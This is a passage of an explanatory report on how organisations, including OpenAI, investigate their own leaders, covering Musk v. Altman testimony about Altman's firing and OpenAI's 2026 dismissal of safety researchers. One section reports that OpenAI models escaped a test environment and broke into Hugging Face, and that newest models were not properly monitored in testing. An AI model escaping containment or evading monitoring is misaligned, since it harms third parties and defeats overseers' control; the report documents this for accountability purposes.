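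The House Oversight Committee opened its own investigation and held a hearing in June 2022. Its chairwoman, Carolyn Maloney, complained that the league and the team had refused to hand over Wilkinson's findings and were withholding more than 40,000 documents, according to Front Office Sports' *Congress Uncovers ‘Shadow Investigation,’ Plans to Subpoena Dan Snyder*. The committee released a 29-page memo alleging that Snyder's lawyers had tried to influence the league's inquiry with a 100-slide presentation of private emails, text messages and phone records. Snyder's spokesperson called the proceedings a "politically charged show trial".

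By then the NFL had commissioned its second inquiry into Snyder within three years. A former employee had accused Snyder himself of harassing her, and the league hired Mary Jo White, a former head of the SEC, to investigate. This time it promised from the start to publish the findings. The league published White's 23-page report in July 2023. She upheld the woman's complaint, which Snyder had denied, and found that the team had withheld about $11 million it should have shared with other clubs. The league fined him $60 million.

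### Stanford's president

Stanford's trustees also promised a public account. In late 2022 the student newspaper, The Stanford Daily, reported that several of Tessier-Lavigne's papers on brain research appeared to contain doctored images. A committee of trustees hired Mark Filip, a former federal judge, who worked with a panel of prominent scientists. Their report cleared Tessier-Lavigne of falsifying data himself but found that people in his laboratories had manipulated results and that he had been too slow to correct the record.

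Stanford's investigation had the same difficulty with witnesses that people later described at OpenAI. The Stanford Daily reported that some people who claimed to know about problems with a paper from Marc Tessier-Lavigne's time at the biotechnology company Genentech refused to talk because the investigators would not guarantee them anonymity. The panel concluded that the most serious allegation about the paper appeared to be mistaken, but the newspaper's sources may have had evidence that the panel never heard. Because the report went through the papers one at a time, readers could see which conclusion was in doubt and that the others did not depend on it. WilmerHale produced no written report, so if witnesses who stayed away from its review came forward now, readers could not tell which of its findings were in doubt.

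### Law, public ownership or choice

None of these organisations had a general legal duty to publish its investigators' report. Securities law required Enron and WorldCom to correct their accounts and tell investors about important developments, which a company can do in a few pages. Federal rules require universities to investigate suspected fraud in government-funded research and to report the result to the authorities, but not to the public.

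Public ownership explains more, because companies with thousands of angry shareholders face heavy pressure to explain themselves. But it does not explain Stanford, which has no shareholders and published one of the most detailed accounts, or the NFL, whose teams were privately owned both when it kept Wilkinson's findings unwritten and when it published White's. Farrow and Marantz report that many executives expected extensive findings from OpenAI because of its charitable status and because the firing had been so public.

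Whether to produce a written report was therefore a choice, and it depended on how much pressure the people making it felt. The NFL faced demands for answers from Congress and its own former employees, and Stanford's trustees faced students and scientists who were reading the disputed papers themselves. OpenAI's staff and investors had the most power over the company in March 2024, and most of them had wanted Altman back, so they had little reason to insist on a report that might reopen the question of his return.

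Whether the accused person was leaving also seems to have mattered. Fastow and Ebbers had lost their jobs before the reports on their companies appeared. Tessier-Lavigne announced his resignation on the day Stanford published its findings, Kalanick went on leave on the day Uber released its recommendations, and the NFL published White's report on the day the other owners approved the sale of Snyder's team. Snyder still owned the team when Wilkinson finished her work in 2021. Altman returned to OpenAI's board on the day the company published its summary.

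Damaging findings may have driven some of these leaders out, and their departure may also have removed the main reason to keep the findings private. Six well-known cases are too few to distinguish between these explanations. The sample is also unusual, because the press rarely covers a private company's investigation that ends without a report, a scandal or a resignation.

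## Sworn testimony in Musk v. Altman, 2025 and 2026

Musk's lawsuit put most of the people involved in the firing under oath. Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, sued in federal court in August 2024. He accused Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust by turning the nonprofit into a business that enriched insiders, and he accused Microsoft of helping them. He wanted both men out of OpenAI and asked for up to $134 billion, which he later said should go to OpenAI's charity, according to Local News Matters. He had played no part in the events of November 2023, but he argued that he was responding to deceptive conduct that the directors had also noticed when they fired Altman, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). In July 2025 Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson agreed that the firing was relevant and ordered OpenAI to hand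 over documents about it, according to the legal news service MLex's *US judge orders OpenAI to provide documents about Altman's firing* (2025).

### Sutskever's memos

Lawyers questioned Sutskever in San Francisco on 1 October 2025. He said he had talked to D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley about Altman's conduct, and that one or all of them had then asked him for supporting screenshots. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he sent the three directors a 52-page memo containing the screenshots, using a form of disappearing email. On the first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He thought the right response was to dismiss Altman. He did not send Altman the memo because he feared that if Altman learned of the discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear".

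Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, asked Sutskever for the source of each item in the memo, and he nearly always named Murati. He said that most or all of the screenshots came from her. He had written that Y Combinator pushed Altman out for similar behaviour, based on Murati's account of a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive. He had also written that Brockman was "essentially fired" from the payments company Stripe, because Murati told him so. He did not check either story with Lightcap or Brockman.

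In the memo, Sutskever named several colleagues and suggested that the directors speak to them. He testified that he did not know whether anyone had done so and could not recall the directors discussing it. When Eddy asked why he had not approached the colleagues himself, Sutskever said, "It didn't occur to me."

At least one episode involved Sutskever directly. He said that Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run. But unless all three were in the room, he must have heard what Altman told Pachocki from somebody else. When Eddy asked whether he had perceived this as lying, Sutskever's lawyer objected and moved the questioning on before he answered.

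The deposition weakens the memo a good deal as proof that Altman lied, but much less as a reason to investigate him. Sutskever came close to drawing this distinction himself when he said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge" and called second-hand knowledge "an invitation for further investigation". But he also said he had learned no facts since then that changed his view.

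Sutskever had written a second memo, about Brockman, and his lawyers had kept a copy. Musk's lawyers demanded it. Hixson ordered Sutskever to hand it over and to sit for a second deposition about his financial stake in OpenAI, according to MLex's *OpenAI co-founder must turn over secretive 'Brockman memo,' US judge says* (2025). Sutskever then limited what he would say at that deposition and set conditions on the memo. A magistrate judge refused to let Musk start contempt proceedings over this, according to Koenig's *OpenAI Co-Founder Dodges Musk Contempt Bid, For Now* (2025). On 31 October the trial judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, upheld the order to produce the memo and noted that the board had reviewed it before firing Altman, according to MLex (2025). The two memos together may account for the roughly 70 pages of material that Farrow and Marantz described in The New Yorker.

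Sutskever appeared before the jury on 11 May 2026 and confirmed what he had written. Reuters reported that he said he had spent about a year gathering evidence for the board. In the deposition he had said only that he had been *considering* Altman's removal for at least a year, while he waited for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam", and that he collected screenshots after the directors asked for them. His explanation to the jury for changing sides in November 2023 didn't withdraw any of the accusations. He said he had signed the letter supporting Altman's return to try to keep the company from being destroyed, according to Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*.

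He had some incentive to testify in OpenAI's favor, which makes his confirmation of the memo more credible. He still owned a stake in the company, which had gained value since he left, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers.

### Murati and the safety board

Jurors watched Murati's video deposition on 6 May 2026. She testified that Altman had told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through OpenAI's deployment safety board, an internal panel that reviews models before release. A lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman was telling the truth. "No", Murati said, according to Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*. She had checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its top lawyer, and found that what he and Altman were saying "were not the same thing". To be safe, she made sure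 the model went through the board.

This is the strongest piece of testimony against Altman, because Murati heard both men herself and the claim is narrow enough to check. But she could not know what Kwon had told Altman. Altman's statement would be false but not a lie if Kwon had been vague or Altman had misunderstood him.

Murati complained more generally about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" and said he was sometimes deceptive with her and others, according to The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos*. But she called her criticism "completely management related" and also criticised the board for firing him, because it had put OpenAI at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". By the trial she was running a competitor, Thinking Machines Lab, and might have gained from Altman's embarrassment. However,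 Sutskever had already put the safety-board story in his 2023 memo, using her screenshots, so she did not invent it for the trial.

Sutskever's testimony makes Mira Murati's part in the firing look larger. In March 2024 she had denied approaching the board. Sutskever, who was a director, testified that she had supplied most of his evidence and that he had probably shown her the finished memo. At trial, he said the two of them had discussed removing Altman "for a long time". Her denial can only be right if talking to Sutskever did not count as approaching the board.

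Toner had said that two executives came to the board with complaints, but they may not have been independent sources. If they were Sutskever and Murati, as press reports suggested, much of what Sutskever gave the board repeated Murati's account, which would make the directors' evidence weaker.

### Toner and McCauley

Toner's video deposition was also shown on 6 May. She said the dismissal had "no one single cause", and that it started when Sutskever contacted her with his concerns, which his lawyer had earlier denied. Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*, quoting Business Insider, lists the causes she gave as Altman's honesty and candour, his resistance to oversight, the complaints of two senior managers and "his manipulation of board processes".

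Toner repeated under oath that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media. "I was used to the board not being ... informed about things", she said, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). She knows firsthand what Altman did and did not tell her as a director. What the executives told her about him is hearsay as evidence of how he treated them, but it is good evidence of why she voted as she did.

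Musk's lawyers played parts of McCauley's deposition the next day. She described "buckets of concerns": resistance to oversight, lies, and worries among OpenAI's senior leaders. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), she said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". She also gave secondhand accounts of a "toxic culture" in which others copied Altman's dishonesty, and of phone calls after the firing in which Altman and Brockman allegedly told employees there had been "an evil coup".

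The November statement accused Altman of a lack of candour *with the board*, and the testimony on that point was less specific than it first appears. The incident Murati described concerns what Altman told an executive. Toner and McCauley could speak about what he told directors. But apart from Toner's complaint that he kept silent about ChatGPT, the press accounts of their testimony give conclusions and few incidents. The Mendocino Voice's report does not mention the story that Altman misquoted McCauley to other directors to get Toner off the board, which McCauley was better placed than anyone to confirm.

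Sutskever testified in his deposition that he thought Toner's October 2023 paper was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish. He had discussed her removal with Altman and at one point supported it. Altman therefore had at least one ally on the board in wanting Toner removed, though he may still have lied about McCauley's opinion.

### Taylor and Altman

OpenAI called Taylor as its first witness on 11 May. He testified that Altman had been "forthright with me and the other board members". As an example, he said Altman had stayed out of the decision to approve a 2024 deal with Reddit, a company in which Altman owns shares, according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. Altman did, however, step in to "bring down the temperature" when the negotiations were heading towards a lawsuit.

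By then Taylor had two and a half years of first-hand knowledge of Altman's behaviour, all of it from after Altman's return. He was also defending his own decision to keep Altman.

Altman testified on 12 May. Steven Molo, Musk's lead lawyer, opened his cross-examination by asking, "Are you completely trustworthy?" Altman answered "I believe so" and then changed his answer to yes, according to Quartz (2026). He disagreed with the witnesses who had described him as dishonest, and he called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". Molo's team also went through OpenAI's dealings with companies Altman has a stake in, including Stripe, the chip startup Cerebras and the fusion company Helion, whose board he had chaired until recently, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*.

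According to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, Altman confirmed in his testimony that he has an indirect interest in OpenAI through Y Combinator. This bears on Toner's 2024 complaint that he had presented himself to the directors as having no financial interest in the company. If he already held the interest in 2023 and told the directors he had none, he misinformed them. The interest would not contradict his narrower statement to a senator that year, that he had no equity in OpenAI, unless a share held through another company counts as equity.

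### The fight over WilmerHale's findings

OpenAI wanted to use the review at trial, and Musk wanted to keep it out. Eddy had already sought support for the review at Sutskever's deposition, where she asked whether he had any reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers. He said no. He confirmed that the law firm had interviewed him, though he couldn't remember its name. He said he had been "too removed from those procedures" to judge the integrity of the investigation.

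Musk's lawyers filed their objection on 24 February 2026. They argued that OpenAI would present a one-sided summary of the findings while limiting their ability to examine the review's scope and independence, according to PYMNTS's *Musk Moves to Exclude Law Firm’s OpenAI Probe From Jury* (2026). They also feared that jurors would defer to a prominent law firm instead of weighing the evidence themselves.

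Gonzalez Rogers largely agreed. In *Pretrial Order No. 2*, dated 25 March 2026, she allowed witnesses to say that OpenAI had consulted lawyers about the firing, which she considered "neither surprising nor controversial". She barred defence witnesses from testifying that a prominent firm had conducted an independent investigation on which OpenAI relied. Letting them describe its scope or nature, she wrote, would require "a mini-trial on the investigation itself". She also saw no basis for admitting the press release about the investigation's results, the board resolutions, emails about the media coverage or a social media post by Murati.

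The judge left two ways to admit evidence about the review, although the legal press read her ruling as a ban. Atkins (2026), in *Ketamine, WilmerHale Probe Off Limits In Musk-OpenAI Trial*, wrote that she had excluded such evidence. Under the ruling, if one side "opens the door" by raising a subject, the other can ask the judge to reconsider, and either side can ask to use excluded material to challenge a witness's credibility. Musk's lawyers therefore had a reason to avoid the review. If they had told jurors that the new board rehired Altman without checking the accusations, OpenAI could have asked to respond with evidence about the review. It is not clear whether jurors heard even the permitted sentence about consulting lawyers.

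Musk complained of "selective privilege disclosures", which suggests that OpenAI had withheld some material about the review as privileged while offering the favourable part. Gonzalez Rogers did not rule on that complaint in the order. No ruling on WilmerHale's interview notes is publicly known, and it isn't known whether Musk's lawyers asked for them.

A written report would probably not have changed the outcome, because it would still have been hearsay and OpenAI would have risked waiving its privilege by relying on it. Taylor, the last director who had heard the findings from the lawyers, gave his opinion of Altman's honesty but could not tell the jury about those findings.

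### The summary against the testimony

The table compares the findings that the Special Committee published in March 2024 with what witnesses said under oath.

| Finding in the summary | Testimony | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Trust between the prior board and Altman broke down | Toner, McCauley and Sutskever all described this | Supports |
| The November statement gave the directors' real reasons | Toner and McCauley both cited honesty, along with resistance to oversight and executives' complaints | Supports |
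| Product safety and security were not the reason | No director named a dangerous product, but one alleged lie concerned a safety review | Supports the wording, strains the wider message |
| The pace of development, finances and statements to investors or customers were not the reason | None of these appears in Toner's list or McCauley's | Supports, weakly |
| The directors expected the firing to ease management problems | Complaints from senior managers were among Toner's reasons | Supports |
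| They did not expect it to destabilise the company | Sutskever had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way" | Supports |
| They acted quickly, without a full inquiry or a hearing for Altman | Sutskever called the process "rushed" and knew of no interviews with the colleagues he had named | Supports strongly |
| They acted within their discretion, but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal" | One expert said that a board could not accept some of the alleged conduct, if it happened | Untouched |

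The expert was David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour. He gave an opinion on facts that Molo asked him to assume. John Coates, a Harvard law professor who testified for OpenAI, told the jury that Schizer's testimony was repeatedly wrong, although his reported criticisms concern OpenAI's transactions, not Altman's conduct. The committee had never explained what would "mandate" removal, so the testimony could hardly have confirmed or refuted that finding.

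### Whether safety played a part

The committee wrote that the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety. Neither Toner nor McCauley said in their reported testimony that the directors had acted for that reason. Murati, whose evidence made up most of Sutskever's memo, saw the whole problem as a management problem.

But the memo that the three directors received before the vote had a section headed "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB", the deployment safety board. Eddy's questions connect this section to GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced in November 2023. One of the specific lies the memo alleged was therefore about whether a new model had to pass a safety review. This gives an actual case in which a question of trust was also a question of safety, a connection that was mostly theoretical when the summary came out.

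Sutskever had listed the incident as an example of lying, which fits the committee's version. A director could have been appalled that Altman misled Murati and still thought the model itself harmless. For McCauley, however, being unable to believe Altman mattered partly because of what OpenAI was about to build. She said there were growing doubts about whether the nonprofit's board was really overseeing the company at a time when "the stakes [for AI safety] were going to get a lot higher".

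Musk's side claimed more than its own evidence supported. Molo asked Schizer to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. Schizer replied that no board could accept this, even if the model turned out to be safe. Murati's account supports the claim that Altman made the false statement. But she also said that she had made sure the model was reviewed, which contradicts the claim that it was released without a review if she was talking about the same model, as the memo suggests. Sutskever did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the panel, or whether Altman had wanted it to. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it", he said.

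Rosie Campbell, who had worked on a team preparing for the risks of advanced AI, told jurors about a different lapse, in which Microsoft released a version of GPT-4 in India through its search engine Bing before the safety board had evaluated it, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. She did not think that model was very dangerous, but wanted OpenAI to set strong precedents before the technology became more powerful. The incident shows that the review process could fail, but it is not evidence that Altman lied about it.

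No independent expert gave an opinion on OpenAI's own safety practices. Musk called on Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, for an opinion on the risks of AI in general, but Gonzalez Rogers noted in her order that Russell offered none on OpenAI's practices.

So the committee's sentence is defensible only if it means that concern about a dangerous product was not why the directors fired Altman. Safety did contribute to their distrust of him, which Taylor and Summers had come close to denying in The Economist. It is unknown how much the safety-board item influenced each director, since it was one section of a long memo that gave them many other complaints to consider.

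### What questioning under oath added

WilmerHale may have learned all of this in early 2024. It interviewed Sutskever and could have asked Murati and Kwon about the safety board. The testimony shows how much the committee did not publish, but not whether WilmerHale had found it.

The deposition told the public much more than the committee's summary had. The committee wrote that the directors acted without a full inquiry, but did not disclose that their main document relied so heavily on one executive. Molo had used that memo to present the accusations, and OpenAI's lawyer brought out its reliance on one executive, which helps Altman. The deposition therefore contains both the accusations and the best argument against them. Neither the summary nor Toner's podcast interview included both.

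Eddy also drew out testimony that reflected badly on the former directors. Sutskever recalled that, on the weekend after the firing, OpenAI's directors and Anthropic briefly discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He was "very unhappy about it" and remembered Toner as the director who most supported the merger. He also recalled her telling executives that letting OpenAI be destroyed could be consistent with its mission. The summary mentions neither episode. Both accounts are one person's recollections, and Sutskever had opposed the merger, which never happened.

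Witnesses in the lawsuit also had less freedom to refuse. Sutskever had to hand over the Brockman memo and could not simply decline to be questioned. The lawsuit produced transcripts that other people could request, whereas WilmerHale gave its findings orally and left no such text. A magistrate judge in the copyright lawsuits against OpenAI later ordered the company to hand over depositions from the Musk case, according to MLex's *US judge in copyright case orders OpenAI to produce depositions*.

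The lawsuit had serious flaws as an inquiry into Altman's honesty. Musk ran a competing AI company, xAI, and his lawyers were looking for whatever would hurt OpenAI. Each side chose which parts of the video depositions to show. The judge gave each party a fixed number of hours and excluded hearsay that a law firm would have been willing to read, such as May 2024 posts in which a former executive, almost certainly Jan Leike, explained why he had left.

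Memory also limited the testimony. Sutskever gave his deposition nearly two years after the firing and repeatedly said he did not remember, including what D'Angelo had said when he asked for the screenshots. WilmerHale began its interviews within weeks or months of the events. Its notes, if they survive, are probably a better record of what people knew in November 2023 than anything the jury heard.

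Many witnesses had money at stake as well. Joshua Achiam, who in 2024 had called the firing a mistake, testified in support of Altman and Brockman. He admitted on cross-examination that the OpenAI shares he had held were worth more than $10 million. Brockman's stake was worth about $30 billion.

### The verdict

On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. They did not go beyond the first question on the verdict form, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The jury was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims, including those against Microsoft.

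Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust. He argued that the breach was not complete, or that he had not known of it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023 and OpenAI removed its cap on profits. OpenAI answered that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that it had set up the for-profit company in 2019, so the deadline had passed long before he sued in August 2024.

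William Savitt, OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, called the verdict "substantive" and said the jurors had found Musk's stories to be "stories, not facts". Eddy later told The American Lawyer (2026) that the defence based on timing "largely overlapped" with the defence on the merits. This is partly right, since jurors had to decide what Musk knew and when. But they did not decide whether Altman and Brockman had breached a trust, and nobody asked them whether Altman had lied to his directors. Neither the jury nor the judge made a finding about the firing, despite hours of testimony on it.

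Molo stressed that there was "no finding on breach of charitable trust" and said Musk would appeal. A successful appeal on the time limit could lead to another trial, in which the same witnesses would testify about the events of November 2023 even longer after they happened.

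## How AI companies investigate their own leaders, and what the law requires

The Oakland trial did not settle whether Altman misled OpenAI's directors, and no regulator has ruled on it. The WilmerHale review came closest to being assigned that question, but its findings are private. DeepMind and Google each told outsiders even less at first about an earlier inquiry.

### DeepMind and Google

DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014, investigated its co-founder Mustafa Suleyman in 2019 after employees complained that he bullied people who worked for him. The company brought in outside counsel. When Suleyman went on leave that August, DeepMind described it as a break after ten hectic years. In December he moved to Google as a vice-president.

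The inquiry did not become public until The Wall Street Journal reported it in January 2021. DeepMind and Google then confirmed in a joint statement that the inquiry had found fault with Suleyman's management style. They said he had received training and no longer managed large teams. Suleyman apologised and said he had driven people too hard. He now runs Microsoft's AI business.

The statement was very short and came 17 months late, after a newspaper forced its release. It still disclosed whether the investigators thought the complaints had any substance, which OpenAI's summary of the Altman review never did.

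In December 2020, Google parted with Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team. She had refused to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models unless Google properly explained why she should. Gebru said her managers had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, promised staff a review of what had happened. Its findings could have embarrassed senior managers, including Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research.

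Google handled the review internally, finished it in February 2021 and published no findings. Dean told staff about new procedures for sensitive departures and apologised for how the episode had affected them. Gebru complained that Google was adopting some of what she had asked for without holding anybody responsible. On the same day, Google fired Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader, after a separate investigation. Although it withheld its conclusions about her managers, it publicly accused her of moving confidential documents and colleagues' private data out of the company.

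Two cases are too few to show how AI companies usually behave. If a company quietly investigates a founder and keeps him, outsiders will find almost no trace of it, and even the DeepMind inquiry stayed secret for more than a year.

### The October 2026 dismissals

OpenAI has dismissed staff after its own investigations. In April 2024, a month after Altman rejoined the board, it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information. Silicon UK reported that the dismissals followed an internal investigation and that it was unclear what the two had leaked.

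Aschenbrenner later said that HR had given him an official warning for sending the directors a memo about OpenAI's weak defences against foreign spies. According to thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, investigators also asked him about his activity during "the board events" of November 2023. OpenAI said that his security concerns had not led to his dismissal.

The dismissals of 2026 followed a much more serious incident. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and code. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, and Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation. Jasmine Wang managed programmes on the safety team. On 1 October The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired all three.

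OpenAI told the newspaper that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The researchers published a letter a week later, and OpenAI responded on X the next morning. It wrote that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) reported that OpenAI also claimed to have found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the three had disclosed. The company denied ever firing anyone, including the three, for raising concerns.

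Those statements did not describe a single violation. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, but the company did not link the pattern to METR or the Hugging Face investigation. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) also reports no more specific reasons from the company.

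Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reported that OpenAI suspected the three researchers of leaking model designs to an outside expert. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, OpenAI had reportedly checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research.

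In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni responded to several accusations. They denied being the source for an article in The Information about models that would be harder to monitor, and argued that the article had damaged their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits for such models. They wrote that Balesni had talked to other organisations with the knowledge of directors and senior executives, and had removed sensitive details from what he shared.

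OpenAI had given Wang access to an executive's email for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked IT to remove it, but IT did not, and the executive's messages kept arriving mixed in with her own. She says she clicked on a sensitive one by accident and told the executive within minutes. Korbak wrote that talking to METR was his job. He said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was firing him for the way he had communicated with METR.

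Both accounts could be largely true. The researchers denied sharing confidential information or breaking the rules in force at the time, but they did not deny talking to outsiders. They also wrote that OpenAI was still developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while the work went on, whereas OpenAI called those policies clear. OpenAI could settle part of this disagreement by publishing the rules that applied in August and September, without exposing a witness or a model design.

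The researchers' use of disappearing messages is weak evidence that they leaked secrets, because people who just want their private conversations deleted would use them too. With the messages gone, the researchers may also be unable to prove that they were harmless.

### The researchers' case beside Altman's

In March 2024 the Special Committee criticised the prior board for dismissing Altman without letting him respond to its concerns. Korbak and colleagues wrote that OpenAI had never asked them about one of the rumoured charges against them, involving a "board-level memo". If they are right and the memo played a part in the decision, OpenAI did to its researchers what its committee had criticised the board for doing to Altman.

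WilmerHale, an outside law firm, examined Altman's case for three months while he ran the company. Press accounts describe the 2026 inquiry as internal, and OpenAI's quoted statements do not name who conducted it. Korbak said a security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building. In both cases, OpenAI published a conclusion but did not release the evidence.

Some of this difference is reasonable. Investigators can sometimes use a message log to establish in an afternoon whether an employee passed a document to an outsider. It is harder to judge whether a chief executive has been candid over several years, because that depends on many conversations and on what he meant by them. OpenAI also has a better reason to stay silent about a leak, since describing the leaked design would spread it further. Employers generally avoid discussing dismissals in public, partly to protect the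 employee, but that reason is weaker here because the three had gone public and were complaining about how little OpenAI had told them.

The inquiry into Altman also mattered more to outsiders because he was the chief executive, and doubts about his honesty were doubts about whether the board could supervise the company. A dishonest researcher can do real damage without preventing the directors from doing that. There was therefore more reason to explain the Altman inquiry publicly than the other one.

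OpenAI did allow a much fuller account of the Hugging Face incident. METR published a detailed report in late August, within two months of the breach. Critics said METR had too little time and access. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that OpenAI gave METR and Redwood access for only six days. Still, the public could read what outsiders found. A report on models is easier to publish than one on a chief executive, who has a reputation and lawyers to defend it, but OpenAI was clearly able to accept an outside report on an embarrassing subject.

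### The attorneys general

The attorneys general of Delaware and California have the broadest power to demand an account from OpenAI's nonprofit. OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware and based in California. In October 2025 both let OpenAI's restructuring go ahead on conditions:

- the foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them;
- on safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, and not the shareholders' returns;
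- the foundation's safety and security committee can order precautions and stop the release of a model;
- the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, stays off the company's board but attends its meetings and receives its information;
- within a year, the foundation must have at least two directors, counting Kolter, who do not also sit on the company's board;
- OpenAI gives the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

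These conditions determine who makes decisions, but they do not require OpenAI to tell the attorneys general about a complaint against its chief executive or the result of an inquiry into him. Kolter's right to information could matter a good deal if a complaint concerned safety, but he depends on someone bringing the complaint to the directors.

An attorney general can also investigate a company and compel it to produce records. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, subpoenaed OpenAI around the beginning of October 2026 in an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and the risks of its models, as Nolan reported. A subpoena about Altman's candour could cover his messages to directors and board minutes, but it would not normally cover WilmerHale's advice, because of privilege. Both attorneys general had their best chance to see that advice in 2025, when OpenAI badly wanted them not to oppose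 its restructuring and might have handed it over voluntarily. It is not publicly known whether either of them asked for it.

### Letters from Congress

Most members of Congress can ask a company for information but cannot compel it to answer. In 2024 Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan wrote to OpenAI about how it protects whistleblowers and guards against conflicts of interest, to see "whether federal intervention may be necessary", The Verge reported. They cited the test of an unreleased version of GPT-4 in India, which Rosie Campbell later described to the jury in Oakland. Because they asked about OpenAI's policies, the company could have answered fully without disclosing any of WilmerHale's findings.

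Representative Greg Casar used the same method after the Hugging Face breach, writing to OpenAI and Anthropic. He then complained that both were unwilling to provide what members of Congress had requested, according to his office. On 29 October 2026, he and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Altman about the three researchers. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was a reason to fire them, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns.

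Constantin reported that the lawmakers wanted answers to 11 sets of questions by 13 November. Citing The New York Times, they also wrote that two employees had warned executives, months before the breach, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. They noted that OpenAI had left this important information out of its reply to an earlier letter. Casar's party was in the minority, so he could not force OpenAI to add what it left out.

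A committee led by the majority party has more power. In May 2026, during the Musk trial, the House Oversight Committee (2026) asked OpenAI for a briefing and documents on the audit committee that the new board had set up to review conflicts of interest involving directors and officers, including Altman. James Comer, the chairman, wrote that OpenAI had not disclosed how the audit committee worked. He cited a Wall Street Journal report that Altman had proposed that OpenAI invest roughly $500 million in Helion, the fusion company. Altman had put $375 million of his own money into Helion in 2021, and the deal would have valued the company at about $35 billion, more than six times its previous valuation.

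Comer also repeated the Journal's claim that the prior board knew little about Altman's investments when it fired him. The Special Committee did not mention this as a reason for the firing in its published findings.

His letter was also a request, but House committees can issue subpoenas, and they claim the right to disregard attorney-client privilege. A committee could therefore demand to know what WilmerHale told Taylor and Summers. Because there is no written report, it would have to question Taylor, Summers or the lawyers about what they remembered, and it would probably have to fight OpenAI in court first.

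### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, is the first American law to give employees of the largest AI developers a protected way to report dangers. According to Fortune (2025), developers' main public duties under the law are to publish a safety framework, release a transparency report with new or substantially changed models, and report critical safety incidents to the state. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a small advocacy group that worked on the law, accused OpenAI of trying to weaken it.

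The law also requires large developers to have an internal channel through which certain employees can report anonymously. The developer must update an employee who reports every month on the investigation and any action taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. If the employee has accused an officer or director of wrongdoing, the developer does not have to share them with that person.

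This rule on accused officers addresses a problem Sutskever described under oath, when he said he had kept his memo from Altman for fear that Altman would make the discussions disappear. But the protection is modest. The law lets the company withhold such a report from the accused officer but does not require it to. It also does not stop the officer from influencing the choice of investigator or learning about the complaint from a colleague.

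The channel also covers only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. To use it, they must believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the law's safety rules. A catastrophic risk means, roughly, that a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. Most of Toner's complaints about Altman would not have qualified, though a complaint that he misled the directors about whether a dangerous model had passed a safety review might have.

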